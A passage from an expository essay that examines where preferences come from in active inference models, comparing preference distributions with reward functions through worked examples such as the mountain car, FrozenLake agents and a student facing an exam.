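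For the source of goals, they turn to enactive cognitive science, a school that explains mind through the self-maintenance of living bodies. In this view, an organism is a network of processes that depend on one another and would collapse if any of them stopped. Things are good or bad for the organism according to whether they keep the network going. A bacterium swims towards food because it needs food to continue existing. Kiverstein and colleagues conclude that the free energy principle needs this account to explain how anything comes to matter to an agent. So even these defenders look outside the principle for an agent's values. (Their chosen source has trouble with the salmon too, since spawning brings its network to an end.)

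### Evolution as the source of priors

The most common explanation for an organism's priors is natural selection. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the aversions to low blood sugar and dehydration as prior beliefs that natural selection can supply, and adds that experience can shape others. Natural selection could explain why the diabetic woman wants healthy glucose, whatever her own history, because her ancestors who kept their glucose in range left more descendants.

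In the 2012 conversation, Friston makes evolution part of the principle. An animal's whole body counts as its model. For example, the wavelengths its eyes respond to embody an assumption about the light around it. Perception and action lower free energy under a given model, while evolution selects among models. He says that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that the principle therefore prescribes a single best inhabitant for each.

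Thornton replies with a thought experiment about robot cameras meant to film a football match from good angles. All of them minimise surprise, but each calculates probabilities differently. A blob of pink pixels appears in one corner of the image. MIN1 considers which three-dimensional objects might cause the blob, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. MIN2 uses only the statistics of the image, by which the blob is unsurprising, so it does nothing. MIN3 avoids areas without texture and moves away until it finds a tartan flag. MIN4 uses knowledge of football, recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees.

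Friston answers that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. MIN2, as Thornton describes it, looks like a strong candidate because its surprise is very low and it has no reason to move. But a designer would reject it because the designer's goal is a good film, and MIN2's film is useless.

Clark makes a similar objection about animals. Many species share a wood, each adapted in its own way, and he doubts that any one of them is the optimal inhabitant. Friston replies that one could, in principle, rank them by the entropy of their sensations over time. But a fox has far more varied sensations than a tick that waits for months on a stalk of grass, and this doesn't make the fox less fit. Selection favours animals that leave descendants, so when survival and reproduction conflict, as they do for salmon, it can favour behaviour that kills the individual.

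A defender might say that the lineage is what persists, and that salmon lineages persist because salmon spawn. That is true, and it explains well why salmon want to spawn. But this is the ordinary Darwinian explanation, and it doesn't favour active inference over reward, because evolution could supply an animal's basic preferences equally well through a reward function. It also explains little about the ascetic or the hunger striker. Clark thinks that much of a mature human mind may depend on accidents of evolution, development and culture, and that how much the principle explains directly is an empirical question.

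### Priors and losses

Proponents sometimes appeal to the *complete class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns rules for choosing an action after an observation. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in at least one. Under fairly mild conditions, according to the theorem, every admissible rule is either the best rule for an agent with some prior over the states or a limit of such rules.

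A related fact matters more for goals. Let L(s, a) be the loss from taking action a in state s. After observing o, the agent should choose the action with the smallest value of

Σ p(s) p(o|s) L(s, a)

The prior and the loss affect choices only through their product. If we multiply the prior probability of one state by nine, divide the losses in that state by nine, and rescale the prior so that it adds up to 1, every choice stays the same.

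Two lizards with the receptors from the first section are each deciding whether to stay in the sun or move into the shade. Each loses something if it stays while overheated or moves while its temperature is in range.

| | Prior of being overheated | Loss from staying when overheated | Loss from moving when in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard A | 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| Lizard B | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Lizard A thinks that overheating is rare and very harmful. Lizard B thinks that it is common and no worse than missing some sun. For both lizards, staying after a hot reading has eight times the expected loss of moving, so both move. After a mild reading, staying has about a fifth of the expected loss of moving, so both stay. An observer who records only their readings and movements can't tell them apart.

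So a theorist can move a goal from the loss function into the prior, as active inference proposes, or move it back with equal justification. The theorem shows that priors can express the goals behind any admissible behaviour, but not which priors an agent has, why it has them, or whether a given animal's behaviour is admissible. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that the theorem may justify treating things as optimal Bayesian agents, but this would require assuming that their behaviour is admissible.

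Other evidence could distinguish the lizards. Before any reading, Lizard A assigns a probability of 0.17 to a hot reading, and Lizard B assigns 0.45. If the true rate of hot readings is 17 per cent, Lizard B has a false belief about its receptors' signals, and a researcher who could measure its expectations would detect the error.

### The principle as a modelling language

Critics have accused proponents of the free energy principle of confusing a scientist's model with the system being modeled. Ramstead and colleagues, in a paper revised in 2025, reply that the principle lets a scientist model a thing *as if* it were inferring the causes of its sensations, whether or not it literally does so.

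Ramstead and colleagues support this by linking the principle to *maximum entropy*, a method for choosing the probability distribution that fits what one knows and assumes as little else as possible. If a modeller knows only the mean and variance of an animal's temperature, the method selects a bell curve, because any other shape would assume something extra. They argue that the free energy principle is the same method seen from inside the system, and that it therefore gives the optimal model for a given state of knowledge.

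They compare trying to falsify the principle itself to trying to falsify calculus. They add that when scientists study a real system, they rely mostly on the specific model, and the modeller must supply its form, starting conditions and constraints. In the temperature example, the modeller gets the mean from a thermometer. For the woman with diabetes, the method would describe her high glucose very well without indicating that she wants it lower.

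Sun and Firestone find this defence "a little too clever". They accept that a framework can't be false, but think that one can still ask which phenomena it helps to explain. They point out that reinforcement can't be false either, but the claim that it explains all human behaviour can be. Klein replies that a theory should do more than fit behaviour, since two theories of grammar may generate the same sentences while only one describes how speakers produce them. He recommends considering the space, speed and energy that a brain has available.

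At the end of the 2012 conversation, Friston said that he would look for a better model if, within a few years, there were no neuronally plausible accounts of planning, attention and other faculties that appealed only to minimising free energy. Researchers have since built many such accounts, but the planning models described in earlier sections also contain preferences that someone specified. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that adding preferences changes the minimum of free energy from an accurate fit to the world to a compromise between accuracy and getting what the agent prefers. Someone simulating a lizard therefore has to give it a preferred temperature or some way of learning one.

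## Where do the preferences in working models come from?

Researchers specify a simulated agent's preferences by hand, take them from a task's reward or from physiology, or let the agent learn them from its own experience or from an expert. One early simulation was used to question whether an agent needs reward at all.

### A car that expects to reach the top

In the mountain-car problem, a standard test in control theory, a car has to park at the top of a slope that is too steep for its engine. It can get there only by first backing up the opposite hill to gain momentum. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, solved the problem with an agent of the continuous kind, which moves so as to make its predictions come true. The agent reached the top because it expected to, and they instilled this expectation in four steps:

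1. They wrote down a desired density, a bell curve centred on the parking place.
2. They built a training environment by adding an extra force that depended on the car's position and velocity. A computer search adjusted this force until the environment's steady-state density was as close as possible to the desired one. The forces alone then carried the car up the opposite hill and back to the parking place.
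3. They placed the agent in this environment for 16 trials with its controls switched off. In each trial a random push drove the car away, the added force brought it back, and the agent learned the parameters of the motion it sensed. (They had already given it the correct form of the equations.)
4. They removed the extra force, switched the controls on and prevented any further learning.

The agent still expected the motion it had learned, so it used the engine to make up for the missing force. It backed away from the goal, gathered momentum, climbed the hill and then applied a small force to avoid sliding down again. A simulated wind hardly affected its path. This worked only when the expectation was precise enough. As the researchers reduced its precision, the car first rocked back and forth until it had more momentum than it needed, then got stuck rocking at the bottom, and finally stopped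 resisting gravity.

The agent learned its expectation from an environment that the researchers had built to teach it. The desired density specified where the car should end up, and the computer search found the route, including the first move away from the goal. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that the desired density encodes an implicit cost function. They didn't test whether the expectation would survive further learning after the training. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* describes a later version in which the agent receives a cost function directly and finds its goal almost immediately.

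The 2009 paper also describes an agent that needed no training, because the researchers wrote its expectations by hand. Its model was a Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system whose path loops endlessly around two centres. The agent followed such a path through an environment where it would otherwise have come to rest, and where nothing favoured that path over any other.

### Numbers chosen by hand

Most discrete models also get their preferences directly from the modeller. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active Inference: Demystified and Compared*, used a nine-square version of FrozenLake, a common test for reinforcement learning. One of two squares has a frisbee and the other has a hole in the ice, and reaching either ends the episode. They set C to 4 for reaching the frisbee and −4 for falling into the hole, which makes reaching the frisbee e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable as falling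 into the hole under the preference distribution. They describe these numbers as a replacement for an explicit reward function.

When the frisbee stayed in one place, the agent averaged 99.9 points out of 100 with preferences and 50 without them. An agent that selects actions only for information has no reason to favour the frisbee over the hole, because finding either one reveals equally well where the frisbee is.

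Leaving out one of the numbers can also have a large effect. An agent that disliked the hole but was indifferent to the frisbee never reached it. The agent didn't know which of the two squares had the hole, so it avoided both until time ran out. An agent that liked the frisbee but was indifferent to the hole reached the frisbee almost every time, in about three moves.

### Spelling out the route

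A modeller who sets preferences by hand also has to decide how much of the route to include in them. Torresan and colleagues tested this in their three-by-three grid, where the agent has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agent always knows which square it is on, but has to learn where its actions lead. An episode has five time steps, which allows four moves, so there are 4⁴ = 256 policies, of which only six reach the target.

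The experiment used four kinds of agent, with ten of each trained for 200 episodes. The kinds differed in whether their goals were hard or soft, and in whether the agent had the same final goal at every step or a series of intermediate goals.

| | Hard goals | Soft goals |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate goals | All ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower to learn, with occasional failures throughout |
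| Final goal only | Slower to learn, with a drop around episode 50, then at least 60 per cent success in most episodes | Similar, with a deeper drop around episode 50 |

Agents with only a final goal spent 14.2 per cent of their time on the target when the goal was hard and 15 per cent when it was soft. They could have spent at most 20 per cent there, because the shortest route reaches the target at the fifth step. With ten agents of each kind, so small a difference is weak evidence that either goal is better.

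The agents with intermediate goals learned less about their surroundings. They settled on one route and repeated it, whereas the agents with only a final goal discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this wider knowledge might help if something blocked a route, though they didn't test this.

### Why unfamiliar plans scored well

The agents with only a final goal also mistakenly came to assign a lower risk to some policies that miss the target than to the six that reach it. The agents had seldom tried these failing policies, so their forecasts for them were spread over many squares. A spread-out forecast is closer to a peaked preference than one that peaks in the wrong place.

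For example, the hard goal described earlier gives each square other than the target a preferred probability of 0.00125. If the agent is certain that it will be on a particular wrong square, the risk for that step is −ln 0.00125, or 6.7 nats. If it considers all nine squares equally likely, the risk is only 3.7 nats. When the goal is the same at every step, even a successful route has a risk of 6.7 nats on each of its first three moves.

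The table shows the total risk over four moves, using the earlier soft goal based on distance.

| | Hard final goal | Soft final goal | Hard intermediate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route to the target | 20.1 | 9.3 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar plan, forecast spread evenly | 15.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 |
| Familiar plan that stays in the corner | 26.7 | 19.3 | 26.7 |

With only a final goal, risk is lower for a plan the agent knows nothing about than for one it knows will work. With hard intermediate goals, the successful route matches the preferences at every step, so its risk is almost zero.

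Torresan and colleagues propose soft goals to limit the problem. In this example, though, a soft goal makes it slightly worse, increasing the unfamiliar plan's advantage from 5.1 nats to 6.8. Their own results are mixed. Agents with soft final goals spent slightly more time on the target but had the deeper drop around episode 50.

Two other features of the agents kept them from failing more often. Unfamiliar policies had a high variational free energy, which made the agents less likely to choose them. The agents also chose each move by its total probability across policies, which was usually highest for moves down and to the right, even when the most probable single policy was one that failed. Trying an unfamiliar policy also teaches the agent where it leads, so the agent can correct its mistake. Torresan and colleagues see this as an implicit drive to explore that comes from the risk term.

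They compare these choices with reward design in reinforcement learning. A hard preference is like a *sparse* reward, which comes only at the goal, while a soft preference is like a *dense* reward, which also gives credit for getting closer. *Reward shaping* adds rewards along the way to guide the learner, much as goal shaping adds intermediate preferences. They conclude that choosing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function, and that goal-directed behaviour does not follow from minimising free energy alone. The mountain car's training resembles an extreme form of shaping, because it gave the agent an expectation about how to move from every position and velocity.

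### Borrowing the task's reward

If a task already has a reward function, the modeller can treat the reward as one more thing the agent observes. The FrozenLake agent, for example, observed its position and a score that was positive, negative or neutral, and its goal of reaching the frisbee was expressed as a preference for positive scores. Torresan and colleagues note that larger applications commonly use this method. Each observation becomes a pair (y, r), where y might be a camera image and r is the reward, and the modeller gives high rewards a high preferred probability.

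This means the modeller doesn't have to decide which images are good. The agent can start with a preference for high rewards and learn which states produce them. In the FrozenLake simulation, the agent already knew that the frisbee was on one of two squares and only had to find out which.

Mazzaglia and colleagues contrast the active inference agent's own preferences with the reward signal that each environment must provide in reinforcement learning. This contrast is much weaker when the agent's preference is for the environment's reward signal. The environment's designer then decides which events produce a reward, and the modeller adds only that the agent prefers to receive it. If the designer moved the points from the frisbee to the hole, an agent that prefers high scores would learn to seek the hole.

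### Set points from the body

A modeller can look up the preferred value of a quantity that the body regulates. Murray-Smith and colleagues give the example of a person who is "surprised" to have a body temperature of 35 °C and is motivated to avoid it. They use "surprise" to mean that the temperature is both unexpected and undesirable. Physiologists measured normal body temperature independently of the simulation, so it is a firmer basis for a preference than a number that the modeller adjusts until the simulation behaves as desired.

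A preference also needs a strength, which a thermometer doesn't provide. Suppose the preferred temperatures form a bell curve around 37 °C. With a standard deviation of 1 degree, 35 °C is 2 nats worse than 37 °C, but with a standard deviation of half a degree it is 8 nats worse. An agent would put up with the cold for a meal worth 3 nats under the first preference but not under the second.

If the modeller takes the standard deviation from the temperatures of healthy people, it will reflect both how well their bodies control temperature and how much a deviation matters to them. To separate the two, the modeller would need to know what people give up to stay warm.

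### Preferences learned from experience

An agent could instead learn what it prefers. The usual method is to keep counts for the preference distribution, as an agent can for its likelihood. These counts are the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. Every outcome might start with a count of 1, which increases each time the agent observes that outcome. The preferred probability of an outcome is its share of the total count.

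Suppose the agent can observe a frisbee, a hole or plain ice, and falls into the hole five times. If each count starts at 1 and each fall adds 1 to the hole's count, the counts are now 1, 6 and 1. The hole's preferred probability is then 6/8, or 0.75, and the agent prefers the hole to the frisbee by ln 6, or about 1.8 nats.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues found this effect when they let their FrozenLake agent learn its own preferences. In some runs it came across the hole first. Since it couldn't leave, it kept observing the hole until the episode ended and came to prefer holes. In other runs it came to prefer frisbees in the same way. When the agent could also learn about its surroundings, it explored at first, but after five episodes it went straight to the hole. They consider such an agent successful by the standards of active inference because it learns a consistent way of behaving and keeps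 to it. They grant that someone who wanted the agent to fetch the frisbee would judge it differently.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, extended the method to agents that receive images. They trained a neural network to model the environment, then froze it so that only the preferences could change, and ran 50 episodes without reward. After each episode, the agent updated its counts for either the hidden states or the types of tile it had encountered.

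The agents were tested on a larger frozen lake, 16 squares by 16, with maps that changed at different rates. On a fixed map, the agents that learned preferences over hidden states kept to a small area. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps, because their counts were then spread over more states. When it changed at every step, they explored less again, and each headed for the nearer of two favourite locations. The agents that learned preferences over types of tile mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, which covered most of the map.

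Another test used a three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents came to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. This resembles the dark room problem, except that these agents learned their preference for the dull view.

The counting rule lets an agent come to prefer whatever it has seen. Other parts of the set-up can slow this down. The agent seeks information early on, which takes it to new places and gives it more outcomes to count, and a changing environment can keep the counts from building up on a single state. Discarding old counts has a similar effect. When Sajid and colleagues did this after five episodes, the agents kept exploring, even on a fixed map. But none of this gives an agent a reason to prefer a frisbee to a hole. By the same rule, the woman with untreated diabetes in the last section would learn to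 prefer high blood glucose.

The researchers still choose the starting counts, the learning rate, the environment and the categories that the agent counts. Agents that counted 64 categories of hidden state learned clearly different preferences on fixed and changing maps, but agents that counted four categories of tile did not. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that designers who use this method give up control over the agent's behaviour. They advise against using the method for autonomous vehicles, where someone would have to establish precise preferences under supervision.

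### Preferences learned from an expert

An expert's demonstrations can provide such supervision. In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) use them to learn the preference distribution. They note that several earlier studies used the final goal as the preference at every time step, although short-term and long-term preferences often differ. In the mountain-car problem, for example, the agent should prefer to move away from the parking place at first and to reach it later. An expert's run includes both stages, so an agent can learn from it which observation to prefer next, given what it observes now.

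Shin and colleagues then turn expected free energy into something that a reinforcement learning algorithm can optimise. They give each step a reward:

R = ln p_C(o_{t+1}) + ln [q(s_{t+1}|o_{t+1}) / p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)]

The first term is the preference learned from the expert, and the average of the second is the information gain. Expected free energy then serves as negative value.

They present the method as a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and report that it performs about as well as traditional inverse reinforcement learning methods.

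The expert plays the same role as the added force in the 2009 mountain car example. Someone has to choose an expert who already knows how to reach the goal. Demonstrations can also mix what the expert wants with what it does to gain information. In the T-maze, a skilled rat reads the cue on every run before going to the food. A learner that treated every frequent observation as a preferred one would come to prefer the cue, and might keep visiting it even when it already knew where the food was.

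### Preferences fitted to choices

Researchers who study people usually want to find out what those people already prefer. They can record a person's choices and look for the numbers in C that would make those choices most probable. Murray-Smith and colleagues propose using active inference models of computer users to interpret how people behave with an interface, though their paper is theoretical and reports no results.

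Fitting the T-maze's scoring rule to someone's choices can't always separate the strength of a preference from the precision, γ, with which they act on it. Suppose someone chooses a guaranteed meal over nothing 88 per cent of the time. Under the softmax over policies, the log odds, ln(0.88/0.12) or about 2, equal γ multiplied by the difference between the two numbers in C. The difference could be 2 with a precision of 1, or 0.5 with a precision of 4. This person may like food a lot but choose rather erratically, or like it less and choose more consistently, and recording more choices between a meal and nothing can't settle which.

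A choice that involves information can separate the precision from the numbers in C, because the 0.693 nats gained from the cue in the T-maze don't depend on C. If reading the cue and staying put are otherwise equally good, the model predicts that the person will read the cue 67 per cent of the time with a precision of 1, and 94 per cent with a precision of 4.

The preferences now come from the person's own behaviour, but the researcher still supplies the list of possible outcomes and the rule for scoring policies. If that rule gives information the wrong weight, the fitted preferences will be wrong too. For example, if this person is more curious than expected free energy implies, the researcher will overestimate the precision and underestimate how much the person likes food.

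## Is wanting an outcome the same as expecting it?

An agent's preferences in active inference are a probability distribution, whether a modeller writes them by hand or fits them to someone's choices. Proponents often describe this distribution as what the agent expects to observe. But people can want things they don't expect. A student might want to pass next week's exam and expect to fail it. If her wish to pass were a belief that she will pass, she would hold two contradictory beliefs.

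### Direction of fit

Philosophers commonly distinguish beliefs from desires by their *direction of fit*. A belief should change when it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire gives a person reason to change the world. If a student opens her exam results and sees a fail, she should give up any belief that she passed. She can still want to pass, and may well book a resit.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, connect this distinction to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume. On this theory, explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, desires don't reduce to beliefs, and beliefs alone never move anyone to act. The philosopher David Lewis added that a person can combine any values with any degrees of belief. The student could want to pass just as much whether she thought her chances were excellent or nil.

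Predictive processing seems to conflict with the view that wanting an outcome is different from expecting it. Clark once described a "desert landscape" view of the mind, with predictions but no goals or reward signals, and Friston has sometimes endorsed it. To object, a critic need only point out that people can want an outcome without expecting it, or the reverse. Steven Byrnes makes this objection in a section he added in December 2024 to *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). He calls the difference an obvious fact of common sense and says he has never seen a proponent deal with it in a way that makes sense to him.

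In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein (2018) argues that attempts to get motivation out of predictions alone either fail to fit the facts or require too much computation. An agent that has only predictions can't compare actions by how good their results would be, so it needs a long list of predictions about what it will do in different circumstances.

His later chapter, *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), discusses a thirsty person who learns that the water is unsafe. The student raises the same problem. Her belief "I pass my exams" must survive a bad mock result if it is to make her study, but it should stop motivating her as soon as her course no longer requires the exam. Junker and colleagues explain that a person with a separate desire can drop the desire and keep her other beliefs.

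The psychologists Yon, Heyes and Press give clinical examples in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020). People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel urges to do things they believe will have no effect. Both cases are hard to describe in a theory that has only one kind of mental state.

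### The student in a discrete model

A discrete model of the student has two policies, studying and watching films, and two outcomes, a pass and a fail. Suppose she gives herself a 30 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 10 per cent chance if she watches films. Her C vector has 3 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The results letter is always right, so there is no ambiguity and G equals the risk.

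| | Pass | Fail | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast if she studies | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.54 |
| Forecast if she watches films | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.42 |
| Preference distribution | 0.95 | 0.05 | |

Studying scores better by about 0.9 nats, so at a precision of 1 she studies with probability 0.71. Her preference accounts for 0.6 nats of this difference, and the rest is information gain, because her result is harder to predict if she studies. Averaged over both policies, she forecasts a 24 per cent chance of passing, so she expects to fail even though she wants to pass.

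The preferred probability of 0.95 doesn't enter into either forecast. If she discovers the exam is harder than she thought, her forecasts get worse and C stays the same. If her course drops the exam, the two numbers in C can become equal while the forecasts stay the same. The model therefore allows the change Klein asks for.

If both distributions are beliefs, the student believes that her chance of passing is 95 per cent and also that it is 24 per cent. A defender can answer that the 95 per cent is a belief about the kind of creature she is, before she takes her situation into account. But a belief about what usually happens to her should change if she fails 20 exams in a row, and in the standard models C doesn't. C guides action but doesn't change in response to evidence about whether it is true, which is what a Humean means by a desire.

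Junker and colleagues reach the same conclusion using an agent that prefers to see red but lives in an all-blue environment. The agent learns to expect blue but still prefers red. They note that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for a probability distribution, which by itself has neither direction of fit. They also cite Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, who argued in 2022 that some terms in expected free energy play the role of desires in the everyday sense. Ramstead is a leading proponent of the free energy principle, so this reading of the discrete models doesn't come only from critics.

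### Expecting one's own actions

The discrete models do merge choosing and expecting, but only for the agent's own actions. The student's probability of 0.71 for studying is both her forecast of what she will do and the rule she uses to choose. The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston says that using expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences. The student doesn't expect to pass, so for her this can only mean that she expects to choose well.

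People also predict that they will choose badly, like the drinkers in Sun and Firestone's example. A modeller can represent this with the habit prior, E. If the student's habits favour films over studying by 0.9 to 0.1, her probability of studying falls to 0.21. She now expects to watch films, even though studying still has the better score and would better satisfy her preferences. The model can't represent her expecting to give in and then resisting, because it uses the same probability to predict her action and to select it. Some philosophers think that resisting in this way requires an *intention*, a commitment distinct from both belief and desire. Junker and colleagues leave open whether the discrete models can supply one.

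### How the two distributions learn

Storing an agent's preferences separately from its predictions doesn't help much if the agent learns both in the same way, as it does in Sajid and colleagues' counting method. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. By chance it eats spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, so it begins to favour spaghetti and eventually eats it every night. A person, by contrast, can tell after one bite that a dish is bad.

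They conclude that such an agent could hardly like one thing and expect another. This is slightly too strong, because the agent can want what it doesn't expect, though only for a time. If it moved to a village without spaghetti, it would quickly learn the new menu but would still prefer spaghetti because of its long tally of past meals. That preference would fade as the new meals added up. Likewise, the student's wish to pass would fade as she failed more exams.

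A modeller can avoid this by fixing C or by giving it a learning rule that responds to how good an outcome is. Such a rule needs some measure of how good or bad an outcome is other than how often it occurs. Junker and colleagues think proponents have to choose between keeping a single kind of state with a single way of learning and explaining how people come to value things.

### A hand that hasn't moved yet

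The continuous form has only one estimate for each quantity, so it can't represent a student who expects to fail but is still motivated to pass. Suppose the pass mark is 50, her mock result was 40 and her set point is 60. If the set point has nine times the weight of the mock result, she is motivated, but she also expects to pass with a mark of 58. If the weights are reversed, she expects to fail with 42, and the gap between that estimate and her mock result is too small to motivate her much.

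No reflex makes a student open a book. Moving a limb is a fairer test because theorists designed this form of the theory for movement. In a simple version, a hand rests 30 cm from a mug. The prior puts the hand at the mug, the receptors signal its true position, and the estimate is the weighted average of the two. The reflexes respond to the gap between the estimate and the signal, and the prior has a weight of 1.

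| Weight on sensation | Estimated distance moved | Gap that drives the reflexes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 cm | 3 cm |
| 1 | 15 cm | 15 cm |
| 1/9 | 27 cm | 27 cm |

The two columns are identical because the gap that moves the hand is the agent's error about where its hand is. An agent that gave full weight to the evidence would conclude that its hand was at rest, and the hand would not move. Proponents therefore suppose that the brain gives less weight to sensation during a movement, so that the false prediction lasts until the reflexes have made it true.

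The mountain car had similar protection, since the researchers stopped its learning before they switched on its controls. Eli Sennesh, then a doctoral student working on related models, called this "downright cheating" in a comment on Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy* (2018), because it left action as the only way to reduce free energy. The criticism is harsh, given that the paper describes the step openly.

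Yon and colleagues argue that the reduced weight results from having only one state. A single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I want it to be holding the mug. More weight on the prediction also means less weight on the evidence, so a prediction that works as a desire can't respond to evidence as a belief should. Yet people can perceive their movements while making them. For example, they adjust when something unexpectedly disturbs a reach they are guiding by sight.

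To see what this evidence counts against, suppose the hand is halfway to the mug when something knocks it back by 10 cm. With a weight of 1/9 on sensation, the estimate of the hand's position changes by only 1 cm. The gap between the estimated and actual positions grows from 13.5 to 22.5 cm, so the reflexes pull harder and the hand still reaches the mug. The model therefore explains the correction, but it doesn't explain how a person could notice, during the movement, that the hand was 10 cm further back.

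A defender might let the agent discount the signals from its muscles but trust its eyes. Accurate vision would then pull the estimate back towards the hand's real position, shrinking the gap that drives the movement. Alternatively, the modeller could add a second variable for where the hand should be, but the agent would then have a desire as well as a belief. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain, such as those that turn motor commands into muscle contractions, may not distinguish the two. They claim only that at least one level does.

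Klein makes a related point in *What do predictive coders want?*, crediting it to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. On most versions of predictive processing, we perceive whatever the brain's best current hypothesis predicts. If so, predicting the goal state would make us hallucinate it, and we would act because of the hallucination. Klein considers this absurd. He finds it more plausible that the brain predicts actions, since an organism can then perceive both its problem and its progress accurately.

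### Clark's single construct

Clark (2019), in *Beyond desire?*, accepts that a single construct serves as both belief and desire, and thinks nothing is lost. He describes desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape our predictions, some of which are positioned to cause action. As Junker and colleagues explain his view, a desire is a counterfactual prediction about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. The agent predicts that it is already in the desired state, and the resulting prediction error leads it to act. The precision of the prediction determines how strongly it motivates the agent.

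The student predicts that she will probably fail whether she studies or watches films. So the prediction that gets her to study must be a different one, in which she passes, and it has to stay precise whatever she learns about her chances. Clark can call this a prediction too, but he then needs to distinguish predictions that change with the evidence from those that don't, which is very close to the distinction between belief and desire. The same applies to *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2024), which starts from the idea that certain predictions have priority over others.

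One advantage of Clark's account is that it allows for states that are partly belief and partly desire, because precision comes in degrees. An athlete's confidence before a race may be one of these, if it partly reflects her form and partly helps her to win. A Humean has to divide her confidence into a belief and a desire, and that division may be artificial.

Precision explains choice less convincingly. People can decide which of two overlapping films to watch, even when the signals from both are equally precise. Clark answers that the viewer predicts that she is already seeing one of them, which raises the precision she expects from it. Junker and colleagues object to this kind of answer because a theorist can always infer a stronger prediction from whatever the person chooses.

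### Thermostats and correct answers

Byrnes also argues that treating goals as predictions makes simple systems harder to understand. One can describe a thermostat as predicting a constant temperature, and the heater as making that prediction come true. He asks what would happen if the thermostat were a bit sticky, if two thermostats had to agree before the heater came on, or if the heater could start only once an hour. He bets that people will find these questions easy if they think of the thermostat as a feedback controller, and very hard if they think of it as a predictor.

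A weather-forecasting supercomputer, by contrast, makes predictions in the ordinary sense, because someone has optimised the signal it produces now to match a later signal. Byrnes calls this *explicit* prediction, and the thermostat's kind *implicit*. Roman Leventov (2023), in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, complains that Byrnes doesn't define the terms, but the description of the supercomputer works well enough as a definition. The student's forecasts are explicit predictions because experience can tune them to match her results, whereas nobody tuned her preferred probability of 0.95 to match anything.

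Byrnes's other argument is about learning. An agent finds out what it should have predicted when a prediction fails, but it doesn't find out which other action would have worked when an action fails. He infers that the brain needs at least partly different algorithms for perception and action, and that a theory that combines them obscures how the brain works. Leventov agrees that brains and machines almost always implement the two separately, but he thinks it is also worth studying the system they form together, as engineers do with two neural networks that they train against each other.

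Both are right on this point, but Byrnes's argument is weaker against agents that plan. The discrete agents learn their forecasts from what they observe and then calculate which policy scores best, so they don't need to be told which action was correct. They already use one formula to update beliefs and another to score policies. Their preferences, however, have no correct answer. The student could learn from a long run of results that her forecast of 30 per cent was too high, but not that she was wrong to prefer passing.

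### What "prior" means

In the continuous form of active inference, a prior is a prediction that affects perception. It shifts the agent's estimate of where its hand is, and this shift causes the hand to move. Unifying belief and desire is a substantive claim here because it implies that people misjudge the position of their bodies while they move, which experimenters can test. Evidence that people can monitor their own movements counts against this unification as a complete account of action.

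In the discrete form, "prior" means only that the preferences don't depend on the policy. The student's forecast that she will fail is a belief about the future, but failing isn't her goal, so Leventov's description of goals as "just beliefs about the future" doesn't distinguish them from forecasts. Elsewhere in his reply he uses "beliefs about the future" and "preferences" as synonyms. Renaming C "desires" throughout the program wouldn't change any forecast or choice, so the discrete form unifies preferences and beliefs only in name.

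The discrete models include a substantive assumption about how much information a preference of a given strength is worth. A Humean can accept or reject that assumption and still hold that belief and desire are distinct.

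## Is a preference distribution a reward function under another name?

Renaming C "desires" would change nothing in a discrete active inference program. The numbers in C can also be converted into rewards and back. But expected free energy does more than average these numbers, so an active inference agent and a reward maximiser can start from equivalent numbers and make different choices.

### From rewards to probabilities

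To turn a reward function into a preference distribution, the modeller multiplies every reward by a positive number β and applies a softmax:

p_C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

Taking logarithms gives

ln p_C(s) = βR(s) − constant

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) use this translation and interpret β as the strength of the agent's motivation. If the lizard's reward is 1 for a body in range and 0 for an overheated one, and β is 2, the preferred probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. In the other direction, the FrozenLake agent's values of 4 for the frisbee and −4 for the hole could be rewards of 1 and −1 with a β of 4. Every preference distribution without zeros corresponds to a reward function in this way, though the modeller can choose the scale of the rewards and add any constant to them.

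The translation also works over several steps. Rewards add up over time, as log probabilities do, so a sum of rewards corresponds to a product of preference distributions, one for each step. Rewards therefore share a limitation of preferences described in an earlier section. A model of an animal that wants to eat exactly once in two steps needs a hidden state for hunger, whether the modeller specifies preferences or rewards for eating.

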